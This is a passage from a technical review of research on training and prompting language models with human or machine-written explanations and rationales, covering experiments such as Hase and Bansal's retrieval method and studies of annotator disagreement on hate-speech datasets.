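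To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the explanations with blank placeholders of the same length on three tasks. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so neither the format nor the extra computation had caused the drop. They also examined 100 errors on questions that the label-only model had answered correctly. In 57 cases the explanation was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it merely repeated the question. For example, the model had to classify a question about what position Willie Davis played in baseball. It wrote that the question was about his position and classified it as "entity", when the correct category was "human beings".

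GPT-4o judged 359 of a sample of 360 training explanations helpful, which suggests that they were mostly sound. Problems arose when the trained model had to write its own explanations. When a model explains before answering, a flawed explanation can lead it to a wrong answer. The models that Ross and colleagues trained gave the label first, so their explanations could not change it. Any comparison between such studies therefore needs to make clear whether the label or the explanation came first.

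### Human and machine explanations in prompts

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared human-written and machine-written explanations without training a model on either. They gave each model a prompt with six worked examples, then a new question. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All are larger than the models in most rationale studies but well behind the leading models of 2026.

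The examples were questions that the tested model had got wrong. The researchers chose six at random or, in another condition, the six for which the model's own explanations scored highest on an automated test of faithfulness. They then kept the selected examples but replaced their explanations with explanations of other questions from the same dataset. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the four models on the two datasets with human explanations.

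| Who wrote the explanations | ECQA: random examples | Selected examples | Selected, explanations swapped | e-SNLI: random examples | Selected examples | Selected, explanations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 79.1 | 80.4 | | 72.4 | 73.7 | |
| People | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.9 | 77.0 | 64.6 | 70.1 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| o3-mini | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 60.8 | 72.1 | 59.3 |
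| The tested model | 75.3 | 76.5 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 66.0 |

Human explanations lowered average accuracy on ECQA with both random and selected examples. On e-SNLI, they made almost no difference with random examples and raised accuracy by 2.5 points with selected ones. These effects are small relative to the variation between runs. With random examples, accuracy with human explanations had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on ECQA and 3.8 on e-SNLI.

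Neither human nor model-written explanations were consistently better. GPT-4o-mini's explanations worked better than human ones on ECQA with random examples, but human explanations worked better on ECQA with selected examples and on e-SNLI with either kind of example. The gap was widest on e-SNLI for the larger Llama model, which scored 80.7% with human explanations and 43.5% with o3-mini's.

The e-SNLI comparison gives the human explanations an advantage, however. Dhaini and colleagues generated the machine explanations with an instruction not to hint at the label. The crowd workers who wrote the human explanations in 2018 had no such restriction and often used phrases that gave the label away. The human explanations may therefore have shown the models more clearly how an explanation leads to a label. A fairer test would give people and machines the same instructions.

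Machine-written explanations produced much larger gains on some tasks that had no human-written ones. With explanations from o3-mini, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 91.6% on true-or-false logical expressions and from 58.7% to 81.4% on sarcasm detection. But the prompts with explanations also asked the model to write an explanation for each new question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples gave 80.6% on the logical expressions and 75.2% on sarcasm, so much of the gain may come from the model's own written reasoning. On arithmetic word problems, step-by-step reasoning without examples gave the highest average, 80.9%, when the examples for the other prompts were chosen at random.

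Swapping the explanations shows that their content can matter even in a prompt. On e-SNLI, every kind of swapped explanation lowered accuracy below the level reached with no explanations. On ECQA, swapping human or o3-mini explanations made almost no difference to accuracy, but swapping those from GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 12.4 points. Explanations that GPT-4o-mini had written for a different dataset lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on ECQA and 11.3 on e-SNLI, less than the 12.4 and 16.2 points lost with its swapped explanations. Perhaps a model can more easily ignore an explanation that is plainly about something else than one that looks relevant but supports the wrong answer.

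## When does a rationale hold nothing a model can use?

Hase and Bansal argue that an explanation can improve a model in two ways. It can supply information that the model doesn't have and can't infer from the input, or it can clarify which task the model should perform. In one of their examples, the question is how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The explanation is that the cities are 400 km apart by road and a car might average 50 km/h, so the answer is eight hours. The distance may be new to the model, and the mention of a car rules out the answer for a plane. A model that knows the distance and has learned from other questions to assume a car gains nothing from the explanation.

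Marked words can help a model only by showing which evidence should count, so they add nothing when the labels already show this. With enough labelled reviews, for example, a model can learn from the labels alone that "dull" counts against a film.

### A task with a hidden rule

It is hard to tell what a language model already knows about films or travel, so Hase and Bansal invented a counting task whose rules no model could know in advance. Here is a shortened example:

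962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, 17, 27, 27

The number at the start, called the index, stands for a rule that doesn't appear in the sequence. Index 962 means the numbers to look for are 80, 40, 17 and 27. The next number, the indicator, is 1 if the model should compare the 80s with the 40s and 2 if it should compare the 17s with the 27s. The label is 1 if the first number in the chosen pair is more common, and 0 otherwise. This sequence has two 80s and one 40, so its label is 1. If the indicator were 2, the label would be 0, because there are more 27s than 17s.

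The explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) gives the rule that index 962 stands for, but the model still has to read the indicator and count. The researchers matched indices with rules at random, so the model can't infer 80 or 40 from 962 alone.

One study trained RoBERTa on 5,000 sequences of 20 numbers. When the sequences shared only a few indices, the model learned the rules from the labels and did as well without explanations as with them. With 500 indices and ten sequences for each, it was only 62.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger RoBERTa did better only when there were relatively few indices.

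New sequences come without explanations, so a second network, the retriever, looks up explanations from the training data. It turns the new sequence and each stored explanation into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. In one version, it retrieves the 36 best matches in six groups of six. The classifier reads the sequence with each group, and the final prediction is the average of the six results, weighted by how well each group matches. For example, if there were only two groups, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, and they gave label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the final probability would be 0.82. During training, the retriever excludes each sequence's own explanation.

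Retrieval raised accuracy to over 98%. Training on 50,000 sequences without explanations reached only 87.1%, so in this task adding explanations helped more than increasing the number of labels more than tenfold. But the conditions were ideal, because the test sequences used the same 500 indices as the training sequences, and all sequences with the same index had the same explanation. The exact rule was therefore always available. Accuracy still exceeded 90% when each explanation contained only half of the rule, or when the researchers randomly shifted the numbers in each explanation by up to two. In both cases the model had to combine several explanations.

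### What made retrieval fail

Removing the index from the sequences lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the retriever could no longer match explanations to sequences.

In another test, every training sequence had its own index and the test sequences had new ones, so no stored explanation was exactly right for them. Retrieval improved accuracy over the model without explanations by 7.6 points when similar indices had similar rules, and by 4.3 points when the rules were unrelated. A retrieved explanation can't reveal an unrelated rule, so part of the gain in both cases probably comes from something else.

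Training also failed if the classifier and retriever started learning together. The classifier first needed some training with a fixed retriever, and the retriever had to be a version of RoBERTa already trained to compare sentences. The system did about as badly with an ordinary RoBERTa retriever as with a randomly initialised one.

The most important failure for rationale supervision involved a spurious correlation. The training sequences were built so that 80s outnumbered 40s exactly when 17s outnumbered 27s, but in the test sequences the two comparisons agreed only half the time. Even with perfect retrieval, accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model gets by answering 1 whenever either comparison favours it. An explanation that named only the correct pair did not help, even when the two comparisons were unrelated in training. A person would read it as an instruction to count those two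 numbers, but the model received them only as two more numbers at the end of the sequence.

When both cues fit every training label, a model can predict the labels without using the explanation, so the labels can't teach it what the explanation means. An explanation loss avoids this problem because the researcher decides in advance how the marks should affect the model. Ross and colleagues did this when they used gradient penalties to make networks switch rules.

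### Six preconditions

Hase and Bansal derive six preconditions from these experiments. The first concerns whether explanations can help at all, and the other five concern whether a model can learn to retrieve them. The examples in the table use a hypothetical model that judges from a menu whether a dish is vegetarian, with access to explanations of earlier judgements. One explanation is that Worcestershire sauce contains anchovies.

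| Precondition | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model can infer relevant hidden information better with the explanation than from the input alone | The model doesn't know what is in the sauce, and the menu doesn't list the ingredients |
| 2. An easily computed feature links explanations to new inputs | The new dish and the old explanation both name the sauce |
| 3. Explanations are relevant enough to other inputs to help predict their labels | The fact about the sauce applies to many dishes, but "the cook added bacon by mistake" applies to one |
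| 4. The classifier knows, or can identify, a useful interpretation of the explanations | It can learn that "contains anchovies" means "not vegetarian" |
| 5. The classifier is good enough before training of the retriever begins | It already makes some use of explanations, so its errors show which ones were worth retrieving |
| 6. The retriever is good enough before training of the classifier begins | It already finds some facts about ingredients, whereas a classifier that received opening hours would learn to ignore them |

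### No gain on three real datasets

The researchers then tried retrieval on e-SNLI and on two datasets, SemEval and TACRED, about relationships between things named in a sentence. In one TACRED sentence, the model must recognise that two people are married. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the 95% margin of error for each difference.

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels only | With retrieval | Difference |
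|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83 | 85.04 | +0.21 ± 1.00 |
| | 10,000 | 85.52 | 86.03 | +0.51 ± 0.98 |
| | 50,000 | 87.90 | 87.55 | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21 | 75.73 | +0.52 ± 2.29 |
| | 7,016 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24 | 84.51 | +0.28 ± 0.81 |
| | 10,000 | 85.51 | 86.14 | +0.63 ± 0.78 |
| | 68,124 | 88.29 | 88.59 | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

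None of the differences is statistically significant. By contrast, doubling the TACRED labels from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the label-only model's accuracy by a statistically significant 1.28 points.

Stacey and colleagues achieved a small gain on the same sentence pairs by using human explanations to guide attention, so the explanations had some value on this task, even if it could not be used through retrieval. The margins in these results don't rule out small gains of this kind.

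Unlike other methods, retrieval also requires an explanation of one example to help with another. One e-SNLI annotator justified "neutral" by writing "Not all babies are blonde." That is unlikely to help with a pair about a man on a couch, and RoBERTa may have already learned it. SemEval had only 203 explanations and TACRED 169. Many were rules, such as looking for "'s husband" between two names no more than five words apart. A model can learn that "husband" indicates a marriage from a few labelled sentences, without the rule.

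Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one precondition was not met, but they can't say which. In the counting task, they could test the classifier with perfect retrieval, but for e-SNLI nobody knows which stored explanation would be best for a new pair. In a shorter paper from 2022, they give three possible reasons for such null results in general: researchers haven't found the right method, the model already has the knowledge, or it can learn everything it needs from the labels.

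### What annotators leave out

Even a method that met all six preconditions would depend on what people had written or marked. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) separates three kinds of information that researchers call explanations. A mechanism describes how the text leads to the label, evidence is the relevant part of the text, and a procedure is a rule to follow, like the one about "'s husband". Marked words are evidence, which in Tan's view doesn't explain anything by itself. For example, one FEVER claim dates the album *No Way Out* to 1997, and the evidence is two sentences, one about the album and another saying that "it" came out on July 1, 1997. The marking doesn't show that "it" means the album, so the model has to infer this.

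Instructions also determine what annotators leave out. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film or avoid it, while a 2020 project asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. Other guidelines that Tan collected require people to leave out evidence. Annotators of one set of scientific claims had to remove any sentence made redundant by the others, and those working on Google's Natural Questions chose the earliest passage that answered the question. Good evidence can therefore go unmarked because the guidelines excluded it, not just because an annotator skipped it.

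Many reviews contain both praise and criticism, and the label depends on which outweighs the other. Annotators usually mark only the words that support the label, so the rationale leaves out the opposing evidence they weighed.

People may also not know why they chose a label. Tan cites psychological research showing that people's accounts of their own judgements can be very inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for instance, people have used legitimate information about applicants to justify preferences based on race. Most people can predict that turning the key will start a car, but few can explain in detail why. Tan also warns that people readily explain incorrect labels, so an explanation does not guarantee that the label is right.

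#### Evidence that consists of an absence

A comment without a personal attack has no words to mark as a rationale. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in three languages, assigns a zero to every word in a non-hateful text. A model could learn from this that no word matters, even though a reader has to check every word before calling the text harmless.

Tan's collection includes one partial solution. People who judged a web page irrelevant to a search had to copy some text showing that the page was about something else, or state that the text hadn't helped them decide. This works when the page has another topic, but a harmless comment may not contain any words that show it is harmless.

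### When annotators mark different words

*Disagreeing Rationales* measures annotator agreement in HateXplain and in HateBRXplain, a set of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. In the table, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overlap is the number of words that both annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Alpha for labels | Alpha for rationales | Overlap |
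|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 crowd workers | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

(The paper gives the same dataset name for both overlap figures, but the lower one presumably belongs to HateXplain. Mathew and colleagues report a slightly higher alpha of 0.46 for its labels.)

Three annotators marked six, eight and five words in a HateXplain post about people who support immigration. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". The training target has four words if it includes only those that all three marked, six if it includes those that at least two marked, and nine if it includes every marked word. The annotator who marked "idiot" was also the only one to label the post offensive rather than hateful, so some disagreement about words may reflect disagreement about the label. Mathew and colleagues report that they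 couldn't always get the person who had labelled a post to mark it, so some rationales justify another person's decision.

The choice of merging rule has had mixed effects. In one comparison in *Disagreeing Rationales*, using every word that any annotator marked, instead of only those a majority marked, lowered macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.682 to 0.662. But it also brought the model's probabilities closer to the spread of the annotators' labels, reducing the divergence from 0.180 to 0.124. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, the divergence hardly changed. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

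Better instructions can increase agreement between annotators. In *X-MuTeST*, annotators' agreement was initially 61% to 80% and rose after further guidance and another round of annotation. Higher agreement makes the target more consistent, but it doesn't show that the agreed words are more useful to a model.

### As models know more

In their 2022 paper, Hase and Bansal expected that language models would need fewer explanations as they stored more knowledge, but would also get better at interpreting the explanations they received. As early evidence of this improvement, they cite a model with 280 billion parameters that could learn from explanations in its prompt.

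Some later results fit the first trend. Zhu and colleagues found that machine-written explanations helped LLaMA-2 most on tasks it found difficult. Their fitted line predicts no gain in accuracy once training on labels alone reaches about 84%. (The published formula has a plus sign where the trend they describe requires a minus.) Part of this trend is unavoidable, because a model that is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points. However, they also saw the trend when they measured difficulty by the length of the explanations LLaMA-2 wrote before fine-tuning, but not when they used the length of GPT-3.5's explanations.

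*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) tests human-written explanations in prompts for classifying relationships between concepts. The explanations raised the F1 score of Claude Haiku 3, a small model, by 18%. In prompts with ten examples, they lowered the score of the more capable Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 24% when it reasoned at length before answering. Capability alone doesn't account for these results, because Sonnet 3.7 in its standard mode improved by 15% with prompts that people had optimised and by 34% with automatically optimised ones.

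Explanations may also help a model use knowledge it already has. In the experiments by Dhaini and colleagues, models wrote their own explanations for the worked examples after seeing the correct answers. The explanations contained nothing else from outside the model, but they still raised average accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions by about 21 points. As with o3-mini's explanations, much of the gain probably came from prompting the models to reason.

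In 2025, Kamp and colleagues still called it an open question when rationales help small fine-tuned classifiers. These studies also used models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which presumably know more of the facts in a typical explanation. A model can't infer from general knowledge how a particular project distinguishes offensive posts from hateful ones, so rationales could still be useful there if annotators applied the distinction consistently.

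The HateXplain dataset suggests that rationales often hold nothing a model can use. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that a model had apparently misclassified and found problems with 335 of the labels, including an inconsistent boundary between offensive and hateful posts. They reviewed only posts where the model disagreed with the label, so the total number of doubtful labels may be higher. If the labels are inconsistent, rationales that justify them will teach the model conflicting rules, however well it can interpret the rationales.
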